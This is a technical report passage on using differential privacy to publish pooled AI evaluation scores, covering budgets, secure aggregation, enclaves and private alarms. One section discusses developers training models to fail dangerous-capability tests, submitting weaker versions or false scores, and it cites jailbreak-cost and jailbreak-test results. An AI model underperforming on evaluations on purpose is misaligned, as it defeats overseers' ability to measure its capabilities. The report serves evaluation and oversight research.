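Group privacy measures how much protection a developer with several models loses when the unit of protection is a single model. Dwork and Rothblum's *Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016) gives the example of a health survey, where people may want to hide information about their whole family as well as themselves. For a group of g models, ε becomes gε and ρ becomes g²ρ.

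The square arises when all the models go into the same noisy figure. Six models can move a mean six times as far as one, while the noise stays the same, so ρ rises 36-fold. If the six models went into six separate figures, each with its own noise, the privacy losses would add and ρ would rise sixfold. Suppose E enters six versions of its model in every round, and the evaluator protects each version at ε = 0.1 per release. Over 96 releases, E's company-level zCDP total is 36 × 0.48 = 17.3, which converts to an ε of about 48.

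Bun and Steinke point out that a guarantee stated only as ε and δ gives no meaningful protection once a group reaches about ln(1/δ)/ε models. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, that is about 14 models.

An evaluator might instead start a new budget for each new model. Suppose E replaces its model every quarter. Each model appears in twelve releases, so no model's total exceeds 1.2. But E as a company has still taken part in all 96 releases, so its total is 9.6 by simple addition. Resetting the budget would be justified only if a new model's results were unrelated to its predecessor's, and earlier models help predict later ones.

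Küchler, Viand and colleagues (2025) show in *DPolicy* how separate leaks combine. In their example, two independent attacks on different machine-learning models each leave the attacker 75 per cent sure that a person's data went into the model. If the attacker knows that the data went into both models or neither, the two attacks together make the attacker 90 per cent sure, because the odds of 3 to 1 multiply to 9 to 1. A rival who suspected that E was ahead in general could combine evidence from E's successive models in the same way.

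They also discuss Wikimedia's daily page-view statistics, whose privacy guarantee protects one user's activity for one day at ε = 0.8 and δ = 10⁻⁶. Group privacy extends this guarantee to a month by treating it as a group of 31 days, which raises ε to 41.94. That is far too pessimistic for most people, who don't read Wikipedia equally heavily every day. Wikimedia already counts at most ten visits per user per day, and Küchler and colleagues calculate that a further cap of 70 per month would lower the monthly ε to 6.72 with little effect on accuracy. An evaluator could similarly limit how many models each developer may enter in a year.

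### Choosing the next release after seeing the last

Evaluators may not know in advance what they will want to publish. If a noisy mean for cyber capability looks alarming, they may want to release another one with less noise. Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016) showed in *Privacy Odometers and Filters* that this complicates the accounting. Earlier composition theorems let evaluators choose each question as they go, but require them to fix the number of releases and the ε of each one beforehand. Evaluators who keep publishing until a noisy result passes some threshold have no fixed total privacy loss.

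"Privacy Odometers and Filters: Pay-as-you-Go Composition" proposed two tools. A privacy filter checks each planned release against a budget set at the start and blocks any release that would push the total loss over it. A privacy odometer has no fixed budget and instead keeps a running upper limit on the loss so far. Adding up the values of ε works for both, but putting the values actually used into the advanced composition formula does not.

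Later work has removed most of the extra cost for filters. Whitehouse, Ramdas and colleagues (2022), in *Fully Adaptive Composition in Differential Privacy*, proved that an evaluator can choose each ε as it goes along, provided that it stops before

√(2 ln(1/δ) × sum of ε²) + ½ × sum of ε²

exceeds the budget. With a budget of ε = 5 at δ = 10⁻⁶, simple addition would allow 50 releases at 0.1 each and this filter would allow 77. Odometers are harder to build because their limit has to hold whenever the evaluator decides to stop, including at the moment when the limit is most likely to be wrong.

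Exact accounting works well when the evaluator fixes everything in advance, but it can fail when the evaluator uses earlier results to decide what to do next. *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) and *f-Differential Privacy Filters* (Tran, Koskela and colleagues, 2026) proved this independently. Suppose the evaluator has two ways to continue its programme, both within budget. One reveals more to an observer who tolerates few false accusations, and the other reveals more to an observer who tolerates many. If the evaluator uses the first published figure to choose between them, the programme as a whole can leak more than the budget allows. Regehr and colleagues show that the excess is limited. Filters that add up ε, ρ or μ² don't have this problem, so they are safer for an evaluator that wants to stay flexible.

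All these filters assume that the evaluator bases its choices on the noisy results. If it schedules an extra cyber release because it saw E's exact score jump, the existence of that release reveals the jump, however much noise the release contains.

### Running totals

An evaluator might also want to publish a running total, such as the number of developers whose models have ever passed a danger threshold. It could add fresh noise to the total each quarter, but a developer that passes the threshold in the first quarter is then counted in all eight totals, so each total can use only an eighth of the privacy budget. It could instead publish a noisy count of new cases each quarter and let readers add them up. Each developer is then in only one count, but the errors accumulate.

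The tree method is a compromise. *A Smooth Binary Mechanism for Efficient Private Continual Observation* (2023) credits it to Chan, Shi and Song and to Dwork, Naor, Pitassi and Rothblum. The evaluator makes noisy counts for single quarters, pairs of quarters, blocks of four and all eight. To get the total after seven quarters, it adds the counts for quarters one to four, quarters five and six, and quarter seven. Each developer is in only four counts, and each total uses at most three.

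The table shows the largest standard deviation of any running total when the whole programme has ε = 1.

| Method | 8 periods | 4,096 periods |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh noise on every total | 11.3 | 5,793 |
| Adding up noisy counts for each period | 4.0 | 91 |
| Tree method | 9.8 | 64 |

The tree method is the wrong choice for eight quarterly reports. It becomes worthwhile only after more than a thousand periods with Laplace noise, or after about 32 periods (eight years of quarterly reports) with Gaussian noise. It would suit a leaderboard that updates daily much better.

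Bairaktari, Dahl and Larsen (2026), in *The Binary Tree Mechanism is Optimal for Differentially Private Continual Counting*, proved that for very long series no method can do better than the tree by more than a constant factor. With Laplace noise, the tree's worst error grows as (log n)²/ε, where n is the number of periods. Their setting allows each individual to contribute to only one period. A developer that passed the threshold with a new model every quarter would contribute eight times, and its ε would rise from 1 to 8. Counting each developer only the first time it passes the threshold avoids this increase.

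### Managing budgets across many publications

An organisation may publish many kinds of statistics, each with its own unit of protection, which makes the total privacy loss hard to work out. DPolicy, built by Küchler and colleagues, handles this with a set of rules, each of which specifies a budget, a unit of protection and which releases count towards the budget. The system checks each proposed release against the rules that apply and refuses it if it would break any of them.

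An evaluator could use such rules to limit the total privacy loss for each developer, with smaller limits for each risk category and each year. The yearly limits would stop the evaluator from using most of a developer's privacy budget in one quarter.

It could also treat public reports and confidential briefings for governments differently. A strict budget would count only the public reports, while a looser one would count both reports and briefings. This follows DPolicy, which allows looser limits for machine-learning models when attackers have restricted access to them. If the strict budget counted everything, a few detailed briefings could use it up and leave none for public reports. The looser budget is still necessary because someone might leak a briefing.

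DPolicy enforces privacy budgets but leaves each organisation's administrators to decide how large they should be. Küchler and colleagues warn that an ε of 7 or more puts no meaningful limit on what the strongest possible attacker could learn. They also acknowledge that the total ε across everything a large organisation publishes will usually be too high to mean much, so they use narrower budgets as well.

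### Who sets the budget and what happens when it runs out

An evaluator that sets the budget alone has a reason to make it large, because more accurate reports attract more attention. Developers would prefer a small budget, and they have some bargaining power while testing is voluntary. Regulators benefit more from accurate results than from developers' privacy. This disagreement can't be resolved mathematically, but for the privacy guarantee to hold, the parties must agree on a budget before the evaluator sees any scores, because a budget chosen to suit the results can reveal something about them. The agreement should also state δ, the unit of protection and the method of accounting.

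A budget that covers only one evaluator also misses the privacy loss from other evaluators' releases. If two evaluators each allow E a total ε of 5, E's overall limit is 10 by simple addition. The evaluators may not know what each other has published, but E knows about every test it agreed to. Developers can therefore keep their own running totals if evaluators tell them the ε of each release.

Under the filter described above, the two-year programme would use up a budget of 5 in the seventh quarter, after publishing five of the twelve categories. The evaluator could still reprint and analyse its old noisy figures, but it couldn't publish new ones. It could raise the budget only by admitting that the original promise no longer holds. Keeping part of the budget in reserve would allow an extra release if a dangerous capability appeared late in the programme.

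Organisations with millions of users can also stop using data from people whose privacy budgets are used up and switch to data from new people. An evaluator of leading AI models can't do this because there are so few developers, and a report that left out the developers tested most would be of little use.

### Choosing δ for a handful of participants

Setting δ = 0.01 permits a lottery with a 1 in 100 chance of publishing E's exact score in each release. Over 96 releases, the chance of exposing E at least once would be 62 per cent. The usual advice to keep δ much smaller than 1/n might still allow this value, because 1/n is 0.2 with five participants. The evaluator should therefore base δ on how bad such an exposure would be and how many releases it plans, not on the number of participants. Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan treat δ as "cryptographically small", meaning far too small to matter in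 practice.

In the 96-release programme, δ is much less alarming. Every release uses Laplace noise and has a δ of zero, so the total loss can never exceed 9.6. Setting δ to 10⁻⁶ for the whole programme allows only for a chance of at most one in a million that the loss falls between 5.6 and 9.6. A stricter δ raises the zCDP total only modestly, from 4.1 at 10⁻³ to 6.8 at 10⁻⁹, with the same noise in every published figure.

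## Who computes the aggregate and who adds the noise

The noise calculations for the five developers assume a curator that holds every exact score, and some developers may not want to trust anyone with theirs. Cryptography and special hardware can compute a mean without showing anyone the individual scores, but this solves a different problem from adding noise.

Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, call the two problems input privacy and output privacy. Input privacy means that whoever processes the data can't see it. Output privacy means that whoever receives the result can't work backwards from it to the data.

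Suppose a perfectly secure machine took in the scores of A to E and printed only their exact mean, 0.62. A, B, C and D could pool their scores and find E's 0.80 by subtraction, so the machine would provide complete input privacy but no output privacy. A curator that published a noisy mean but kept the exact scores on an unprotected laptop would provide output privacy but no input privacy.

*A Comprehensive Guide to Differential Privacy* (2025) distinguishes central, local and distributed trust models. In the central model a curator adds the noise, in the local model each participant adds its own, and in the distributed model the participants produce the noise together. A hardware enclave is a variant of the central model in which a protected program replaces the curator.

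### A trusted curator

The developers give the curator their exact scores, and everyone else sees only the noisy mean. With Laplace noise at ε = 1, the standard deviation of the noise is 28 points for five participants and 3.6 points for 39, the number of text models in MLCommons' jailbreak test. As before, if A, B, C and D collude, they can estimate E's score only with an error whose standard deviation is 1.41 times the full range of scores. All figures for noise and for the invented scores in this section are this report's own calculations.

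However, a curator that colludes with a rival can hand over E's score. A thief or a careless employee could expose the score too. The curator also has to keep the noise secret, because anyone who knows it can subtract it from the published mean.

Readers can't check that the curator added the noise properly. A published mean of 0.71 could come from a single random draw, or the curator could have drawn 20 times and published the value it liked best. Choosing the value closest to the exact mean would also weaken the privacy guarantee.

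An outside evaluator usually grades the answers itself, so it already knows the scores and is the obvious curator. The other arrangements are more useful when developers test their own models, or when several evaluators want to pool results without showing them to one another.

### Noise added by each developer

In local differential privacy, each developer adds noise to its own score before sending it to anyone. A score can vary by up to 1, so at ε = 1 the noise has a standard deviation of 141 points. E might send its score of 0.80 as −0.35 or 1.90. The noise in the evaluator's average has a standard deviation of 63 points with five participants and 23 with 39.

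The evaluator and all four rivals gain nothing by colluding, because together they still have only E's noisy score, with an error of 1.41. The rivals would face the same error with a trusted curator, but here the evaluator faces it too. *Differentially Private Multi-party Computation* (2014) uses this strict standard, in which each party's data must stay uncertain even to someone who knows everyone else's. It proves that randomized response is the best possible method when each party has a single yes-or-no answer.

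With local noise, the mean is less accurate because every developer adds noise separately. The noise partly cancels, so the error shrinks with the square root of the number of developers. A curator adds the same amount of noise as one developer, and adds it only once, to the total, so the error shrinks in proportion to the number of developers. Local noise would need 39², or 1,521, developers to match the accuracy that a curator gets from 39. *Distributed Private Data Analysis* (2011) proved that no local method can avoid this problem if participants exchange only a few rounds of messages, because the error in a count must then grow roughly as the square root of the number of participants.

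Developers could each add less noise if outsiders saw only the total, because each developer's noise would then help hide the others' scores. In an example from *Private Federated Statistics in an Interactive Setting* (2022), people who each add noise at ε = 3 get a guarantee of ε = 1 for the combined result (at δ = 10⁻⁶), but only if more than 1,000 take part. The paper's system publishes nothing if too few people respond.

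### Secure aggregation with shares of noise

Secure aggregation lets a collector learn the sum of several numbers. *SASH* (2021) defines the aim as revealing no additional sensitive information. A common method hides each number with random masks that cancel in the total. Suppose D and E write their scores as 65 and 80 hundredths and privately agree on a random number, 412. D adds it and sends 477. E subtracts it and gets −332, which becomes 668 because the numbers wrap round at 1,000. The collector adds 477 and 668 to get 1,145, which wraps round to 145, the correct total. With five developers, every pair does the same, so each score has four masks.

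The exact total would still allow the subtraction attack, so each developer also adds a share of the noise before masking. With Gaussian noise, each of five developers can add noise with a fifth of the required variance. Laplace noise can also be split, but the shares follow a different distribution with a much sharper peak at zero.

Developers who collude know their own shares of the noise and can subtract them. If five developers split Laplace noise at ε = 1 and four of them collude, only E's share still protects E. Half the time that share is smaller than 0.10, so the colluders' estimate of E's score would be off by less than 0.10. The original guarantee no longer holds, and no finite ε describes the remaining protection.

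*Differentially Private Bayesian Learning on Distributed Data* (2017) gives a remedy for Gaussian noise, and the same rule works for Laplace shares. Each developer adds enough noise that the honest developers' shares alone provide all the required noise. If up to c of the n developers might collude, each share needs 1/(n − c) of the required variance instead of 1/n. A single curious rival counts as c = 1, because it knows its own share. The larger shares increase the standard deviation of the noise in the mean by a factor of √(n/(n − c)).

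With five developers, guarding against one insider gives a standard deviation of 32 points. The standard deviation rises to 37 for two colluders, 45 for three and 63 for four, which is no better than local noise. With 39 developers, guarding against 19 colluders raises it only from 3.6 to 5.1 points.

Secure aggregation must also handle participants that drop out. If E disappears after the others have added their masks, the masks they share with E no longer cancel. *SoK* (2026) reports that some protocols let the remaining participants rebuild the missing masks from backup pieces. A dishonest server could then claim that E had dropped out, obtain its masks and uncover the number E had sent. Each participant therefore uses two masks, one for dropouts and one for privacy, and the server may ask the others to rebuild only one of them.

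When a participant drops out, the aggregate also loses the noise that participant would have added. In *Dordis* (2022), participants add extra noise in advance and the server later removes what isn't needed. The server could remove too much by reporting fewer dropouts than there were, so the protocol lets participants check the number.

### A hardware enclave

An enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer whose memory the chip encrypts so that even the company operating the computer can't read it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how outsiders can check what software is running inside an enclave, a process called attestation. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The chip uses this key to sign a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the enclave's software. The manufacturer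 publishes certificates showing that the key belongs to a genuine chip.

The five developers could agree on a short program that reads their scores, computes the mean, adds Laplace noise once, prints the result and deletes everything else. Each developer would check the program and its attestation before sending an encrypted score. Nobody would see another developer's exact score, and the noise would be no larger than with a trusted curator.

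This protection could fail if the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer colluded, if the software had a flaw, or if the chip's secrets leaked. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) suggests running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each party can choose which attestation to trust. This makes the result harder to fake but the confidential data easier to steal, because a single broken enclave can leak it.

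Enclaves also make it harder to track a privacy budget. Schnabl and colleagues' design starts each user session with empty memory and no permanent storage, so no trace of earlier prompts remains. An averaging program built this way couldn't record how much of the budget it had already used. Anyone able to rerun it on the same scores would get fresh noise each time and could average the noise away. To prevent this, the developers would have to approve each run, or the program would have to check a tamper-proof record outside the enclave.

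The table compares the arrangements at ε = 1, assuming that developers score their own tests when they add noise locally or use secure aggregation.

| Arrangement | Who sees E's exact score, besides E | Who could break E's guarantee | Noise, 5 participants | Noise, 39 participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted curator | The curator | The curator alone | 28 points | 3.6 points |
| Local noise | Nobody | No group of outsiders | 63 points | 23 points |
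| Secure aggregation, guarding against one insider | Nobody | Two or more rivals | 32 points | 3.7 points |
| Secure aggregation, guarding against all rivals | Nobody | No group of rivals | 63 points | 23 points |
| Enclave | Nobody | The cloud provider and chip manufacturer together | 28 points | 3.6 points |

Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* describes a system that combines an enclave with output noise to study how people use the Recorder app on Pixel phones. A language model classifies the data inside the enclave, and Google publishes only noisy totals, which protect each user at ε = 1. That noise distorts totals far less for an app with many users than for a group of five developers.

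### What researchers have built for AI evaluations

The systems built so far for AI evaluations mostly protect the inputs, namely the model's weights and the test questions. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) presents a platform that offers five ways to run a private benchmark. The parties can trust the model's owner, the benchmark's owner or a third party to run it, or they can use an enclave or cryptography instead.

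They timed the last three options. For the language model Llama2-7B, an enclave took about 1 per cent longer per question than a trusted third party. The cryptographic method took about 230 times as long and sent nearly 200,000 gigabytes of data for 5,153 questions. That overhead comes from running a whole model in secret, whereas adding up five masked scores takes almost no computing. Whichever method the parties chose, TRUCE posted the results on a public leaderboard and did not try to limit what readers could infer from them.

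Later in 2024, the non-profit OpenMined tried an enclave with staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which used the old open model GPT-2 and five rows from a public biology dataset in place of secret assets. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including just over one minute for the transfer and computation. Only the researcher who started the test received the result, but the paper describes no noise or other limit on what that result could reveal.

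In *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, Beers and Toner (2025) add that Anthropic could read the institute's evaluation code but not its data. OpenMined was still working on ways to hide the code too.

The next trial used a model and prompts that were actually secret. Google DeepMind announced it in August 2026, and *Double Blind Evals* gives the technical details. The evaluation non-profit AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on prompts from MLCommons' AILuminate benchmark that no model had ever processed. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a separate test with its own private prompts. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

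The general design sends evaluators only summary figures, but in the MLCommons test AVERI's staff decrypted the responses and marked them. AVERI therefore held much more information about the model than a single score. Neither the technical report nor the announcement, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), gives any scores or describes any added noise. The trial showed that a developer and an evaluator can keep their assets from each other, but it didn't address what a published result would reveal.

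Schnabl and colleagues' prototype is the most public design, because it writes the exact result to a public log alongside the model's hash. If E had an unreleased model tested this way and later released the weights, anyone could hash them and find the old score in the log.

All these systems evaluate one model at a time. To produce a pooled result, a second enclave would have to collect attested scores from several tests, average them and add noise. This would take little computing, because the second enclave would handle only a few numbers.

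### Why a developer might submit a false result

If a regulator scrutinizes the industry whenever the mean on a dangerous-capability test gets too high, E might want its model to appear weaker than it is. If developers report their own scores, E can send 0.30 instead of 0.80. If the evaluator runs the test, E can submit a weaker version of its model or train the model to fail. On a benchmark used for marketing, developers have an incentive to make their models appear stronger.

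E's false report would lower the mean from 0.62 to 0.52. With an exact mean, anyone who knew the other four scores could work out what E had reported, and could challenge that score when E released the model. At ε = 1, the noise hides this 10-point drop as well as it would hide a real difference between 0.30 and 0.80. Adding participants wouldn't make the lie easier to detect, because its effect on the mean would shrink along with the noise.

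The guarantee protects any score E submits, whether true or false. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues argue more generally that privacy is in tension with verification.

A trusted curator sees the exact scores, so it can still investigate E's 0.30 by comparing it with E's other results or running the test again. With local noise, nobody has an exact score to check, and E can also distort the mean more. Sending −2 would lower the mean by 0.56, while a false score of 0 sent to a curator would lower it by only 0.16. The −2 wouldn't prove that E had cheated, because an honest developer with a score of 0.80 would send a number below −2 about 3 per cent of the time.

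Secure aggregation hides even the noisy number each developer sends, so E could send −5, or leave out its share of the noise and weaken everyone else's protection. Developers could use zero-knowledge proofs, which Tlaie and Farrell describe as a way to show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. Such a proof could show that a hidden score lies between 0 and 1, but not that 0.30 is the right score.

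### What attestation can and cannot prove

An enclave could prevent false reports by running the test itself. Attestation can show that a genuine chip ran a particular program on a model and a set of questions with particular hashes, and produced a particular result. So E can't alter its score afterwards or switch models after agreeing which one to test.

The hash can't show that E submitted its strongest model. Schnabl and colleagues partly solve this by running the public service in an enclave too, so users can check that they are talking to the model that passed the audit. That works only for models with outside users, so a developer could still keep a more capable model for internal use and never submit it.

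Even when nobody cheats, a test can understate a model's ability. Schnabl and colleagues had to compress Llama 3.1 to fit it into their enclave, where it scored 51.4 per cent on the knowledge test MMLU. The uncompressed model scored 58.9 per cent on an ordinary graphics processor, though compression wasn't the only difference between the two runs.

Attestation is also only as trustworthy as the software it covers. In the Gemini trial, some of Google's code was proprietary and the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the exact operating system to check its hash, and Google's own services signed and verified the attestation. Google also operated the cloud, so an evaluator worried about collusion between the cloud provider and the chip manufacturers had to trust the company whose model it was testing.

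The evaluator's questions need checking too. Rajore and colleagues suggest that an auditor inspect a random sample. If fewer than 95 per cent of a benchmark's questions were sound, the chance that 100 randomly chosen ones would all be sound is at most 0.6 per cent. To prevent it from swapping in worse questions later, the evaluator must first publish a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the questions without revealing them. The enclave then checks that the test uses the same questions.

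None of this would reveal that a developer had trained its model to do badly on tests. The enclave would run the right model on the right questions and report the score accurately, but the score would be misleading. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) call making tests robust to such training "a very difficult open problem". They suggest that special hardware could plausibly verify that no such training had taken place, but that doing so while keeping the developer's methods private would be very difficult.

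## What the noise costs when the results concern safety

Even if every developer submits its best model and the curator adds noise only once, the published figure can be too inaccurate to use. For a mean with Laplace noise, the standard deviation of the error is

√2 × range / (nε),

where the range is the gap between the lowest and highest possible scores and n is the number of participants. The table gives this error in points for scores from 0 to 100 (own arithmetic, like all the noise and alarm figures that follow).

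| Participants | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 283 | 28 | 14 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 141 | 14 | 7.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 39 | 36 | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 14 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 500 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |

Doubling the number of participants halves the error, and so does doubling ε. With five developers, an evaluator would need an ε of 20 to get the accuracy that 100 developers give at ε = 1. There aren't another 95 leading developers to add, so an evaluator that wants a more accurate mean has to accept a weaker privacy guarantee.

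Breaking the results down into smaller groups makes the noise worse. Only two of the five developers in the example, C and E, are based in Europe, and a mean for those two at ε = 1 would have noise of 71 points. Near and Darais list the larger effect on small groups as a hazard because it can create or amplify bias.

The evaluator can at least tell readers exactly how much noise to expect, so they can work out a margin of error. Statistical agencies using older methods often kept the details secret. As an example of what can go wrong, *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* reports that researchers found errors of up to 15 per cent in US statistics about men and women over 65, and traced them to mistakes in the system meant to protect privacy.

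### An accurate mean for five developers

If the evaluator wants the mean of five scores to be accurate to within 2 points (one standard deviation), the formula gives ε = 1.414/(5 × 0.02), or about 14.

At that value, changing one developer's record can multiply the probability of an outcome by about 1.4 million. A reader who gave E a one in a million chance of a high score could end up thinking a high score more likely than not. The four colluding rivals would know E's score to within 10 points, five times the error in the mean. If they accepted a 5 per cent chance of wrongly suspecting E when its score was 0.30, they would detect a score of 0.80 more than 99 per cent of the time.

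Captain Compliance's *Understanding NIST SP 800-226* summarizes the NIST guidelines as warning that an ε above 10 may give no meaningful protection, especially to outliers. E, the developer with the most to hide, is the outlier here, so it would get the least protection.

A different kind of noise would let the evaluator use a lower ε, but it wouldn't help E much. In *The Optimal Mechanism in Differential Privacy*, Geng and Viswanath (2012) found the noise that gives the smallest error for a given ε when the curator knows only the sensitivity and the published figure can be any number. Its density falls in steps instead of along a smooth curve. At ε = 1, it reduces the error for five developers only from 28.3 points to 27.7. The gain is large at weaker privacy levels, where the evaluator could reach its 2-point target with an ε of about 6.5 instead of 14.

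But about 98 per cent of the time, this noise would move the mean by less than 1.8 points, so the colluders could usually work out E's score to within 9 points. The privacy guarantee depends on the other 2 per cent of cases, in which the error is larger and can exceed 20 points. Even with an epsilon of 6.5, one record can still change the probability of a given published result by a factor of about 650.

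### MLCommons' results with noise added

MLCommons published its jailbreak results without noise, so we can see which of its findings would have survived added noise. The calculation below assumes that every system counts equally and that its share of safe responses can change by anything from −100 to +100 percentage points under attack, a range of 2 when expressed as a proportion. This wide range seems reasonable because Goel and colleagues report that one attack technique succeeded every time against one image model and never against another.

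| Published result | Systems | Change under attack, in points | Noise at ε = 1, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text models, overall | 39 | −19.8 | 7.3 |
| Text models, each of 12 hazard categories | 39 | −6.4 to −25.7 | 87 |
| Image models, overall | 5 | −25.3 | 57 |
| Image models, each of five hazard categories | 5 | −13.6 to −29.9 | 283 |

In each row of the table, ε = 1 is the budget for that row's results alone. Publishing all four sets would bring the total ε to 2 for the text models and 2 for the image models.

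The main finding would almost always survive the noise. The published drop for the text models would fall between about 8 and 32 points nine times out of ten, and the attacks would appear to have had no effect or made the models safer only about 1 per cent of the time. MLCommons also published the averages before and after the attacks. If these two averages shared the same budget, each would have 7.3 points of noise, and the drop calculated from them would have 10.3.

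The breakdown by hazard would be lost. Every system counts in all 12 categories, so each category gets only a twelfth of the privacy budget. Goel and colleagues found that the drop in every category except sexual content was within 6 points of the overall figure, and concluded that no single hazard was responsible for the result. Laplace noise of 87 points would hide that pattern. Gaussian noise with δ = 0.00001 would be 66 points, which is still too much. Reducing the Laplace noise to 5 points would take about 680 systems.

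The noise also makes the result for the image models unreliable, although the drop was larger. With five systems, the noisy figure would have the wrong sign about 27 per cent of the time, and readers might then conclude that attacks make models safer.

MLCommons could halve the noise by clipping each change to at most 50 points in either direction, but each hazard category would still have 44 points of noise. These amounts also protect only one system at a time. If one developer had made four of the 39 text models, protecting all four together would take 29 points of noise, and even the main finding would be in doubt.

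### Why ordinary measurement error isn't privacy

Test scores contain some error before anyone adds noise. A model that has a 50 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will not get exactly half of them right. On 280 questions, about the size of the AI Security Institute's biology and chemistry sets, the standard deviation of its score is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 280) = 0.030,

or 3 points. The error in a mean of five such scores would be about 1.3 points if the models' errors were independent, and closer to 3 if the questions happened to favour all five. Privacy noise for five developers at ε = 1 is therefore roughly 10 to 20 times larger than the error that readers of evaluation results already accept.

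An evaluator can't count the existing sampling error towards the guarantee and add less noise, because differential privacy takes the data as given. As *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics* explains, the probabilities in the definition come only from the curator's procedure, not from randomness in the data. If E got 224 of 280 questions right, the results file contains 0.80, and colluders who subtract the other four scores from an exact total recover 0.80. Sampling error leaves them slightly unsure how E would score on different questions, but its standard deviation is only 2.4 points, so they can be confident that E's ability is above 0.70.

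If sampling error counted as the noise that differential privacy requires, its ε would be at least 150. This is because a model with an 80 per cent chance of answering each question correctly is about 10⁶⁵ times as likely to get exactly 224 right as a model with a 30 per cent chance. The protection would also get weaker whenever the evaluator added questions to improve the test.

### Conclusions about the whole group

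More participants can make up for privacy noise when the question is about the whole group. *The Test of Tests* (2023) presents a method for making existing statistical tests private and calculates how much extra data this takes. Suppose an ordinary test finds a real effect 80 per cent of the time and raises a false positive 5 per cent of the time. At ε = 1, the private version needs at most five times as much data to do equally well. To find the effect 95 per cent of the time, it needs six times as much, or 3.6 times with an optimised version. At ε = 0.01, the multiples for 95 per cent rise to 52 and, with the optimised version, 41.

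If results from 20 developers would be enough to show that a new kind of safeguard works on average, results from 100 would show it with differential privacy at ε = 1. That is a lot of developers for an industry with so few leading ones, but it does mean that adding participants can make up for the noise.

### A public alarm about one developer

Adding participants does not make up for the noise when the question is about one of them. Suppose the evaluator wants to raise an alarm if any developer's model has crossed a danger threshold, without saying whose, and only E's model has crossed it. If E's model had not crossed it, the evaluator should raise no alarm. The two cases differ only in E's record, so differential privacy limits how much the probability of an alarm can differ between them.

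The earlier limit on how well a rival can detect E's high score therefore applies equally to the public. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics* credits this result to Wasserman and Zhou. A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate can catch at most 14 per cent of true cases at ε = 1 and 37 per cent at ε = 2. The limit is the same whether there are five participants or 5,000.

Suppose one round of testing in ten includes a model over the threshold. In 1,000 rounds, the alarm at ε = 1 would catch about 14 of the 100 true cases and miss 86. It would also sound in about 45 of the 900 rounds with no such model, so about three in four alarms would be false. A government that acted on these alarms would soon stop responding to them, and it would be wrong to feel reassured when no alarm sounded.

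Those are the best possible results, because they assume the evaluator uses its whole privacy budget on one alarm. If it spread ε = 1 over 12 risk categories and four quarters, each of the 48 alarms would detect at most 5.1 per cent of true cases, hardly better than an alarm that sounded at random. The programme would still produce two or three false alarms a year.

To catch 95 per cent of true cases with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, the evaluator needs an ε of at least 2.94. It can achieve this with randomized response, by giving the true answer 95 per cent of the time. Some developers might accept that ε for a single announcement, but over 48 announcements the total would be 141 by simple addition.

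The US Census Bureau set a precedent for a weaker guarantee than ε = 1. For its 2020 redistricting data, it chose a total privacy loss at which an observer who accepts a 5 per cent false-alarm rate could detect a change in one person's record up to 74 per cent of the time. An evaluator that adopted the same total and used Gaussian noise could catch 74 per cent of true cases with one alarm. But the bureau spread its privacy loss over millions of statistics, so no single statistic revealed nearly that much about anyone. An alarm would concentrate the whole loss on the fact that E most wants to hide.

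A private alarm works much better when several developers' models cross the threshold. Suppose the evaluator adds Laplace noise to the number of models over the threshold and sounds the alarm if the noisy count is high enough. The table shows how often the alarm would sound.

| Models over the threshold | Chance of an alarm at ε = 1 | Chance of an alarm at ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 14% | 37% |
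| 2 | 37% | 91% |
| 3 | 75% | 99% |
| 4 | 91% | over 99% |
| 5 | 97% | over 99% |

For one model, the noisy count does as well as any private method could at these two values of ε. It does worse at ε = 3, where Geng and Viswanath's formula gives a 75 per cent chance of detection and the theoretical limit is 95 per cent.

Private alarms can therefore warn of a change across an industry. *Differentially Private Change-Point Detection*, by Cummings, Krehbiel and colleagues, studies the related problem of finding the moment when a stream of personal data starts to follow a different pattern. One of its examples is monitoring for disease outbreaks, where many people's records change together. But dangerous AI capabilities may well appear in one developer's model first. By the time three developers have crossed the threshold and the alarm is fairly reliable, the warning may be months late.

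### What an average of safeguards would hide

Safeguards can differ greatly between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the non-profit FAR.AI (2026) compared four leading models under the same conditions and named them in its results. It estimated how much an attacker using its tools would have to spend to find a reliable way past each model's safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and put the cost at more than $14,000 for each.

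If FAR.AI had published only the average cost of breaking the four models, it would have been about $7,100 (counting the two strongest models at $14,000 each and Gemini at $300). None of the models is close to that figure. The average would also have barely reflected an improvement where it was most needed. If Grok became ten times as expensive to break, the average would rise by about $130, or less than 2 per cent.

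Averaging the logarithms of the costs gives the weak models more weight and produces about $1,400, still more than 20 times Grok's figure.

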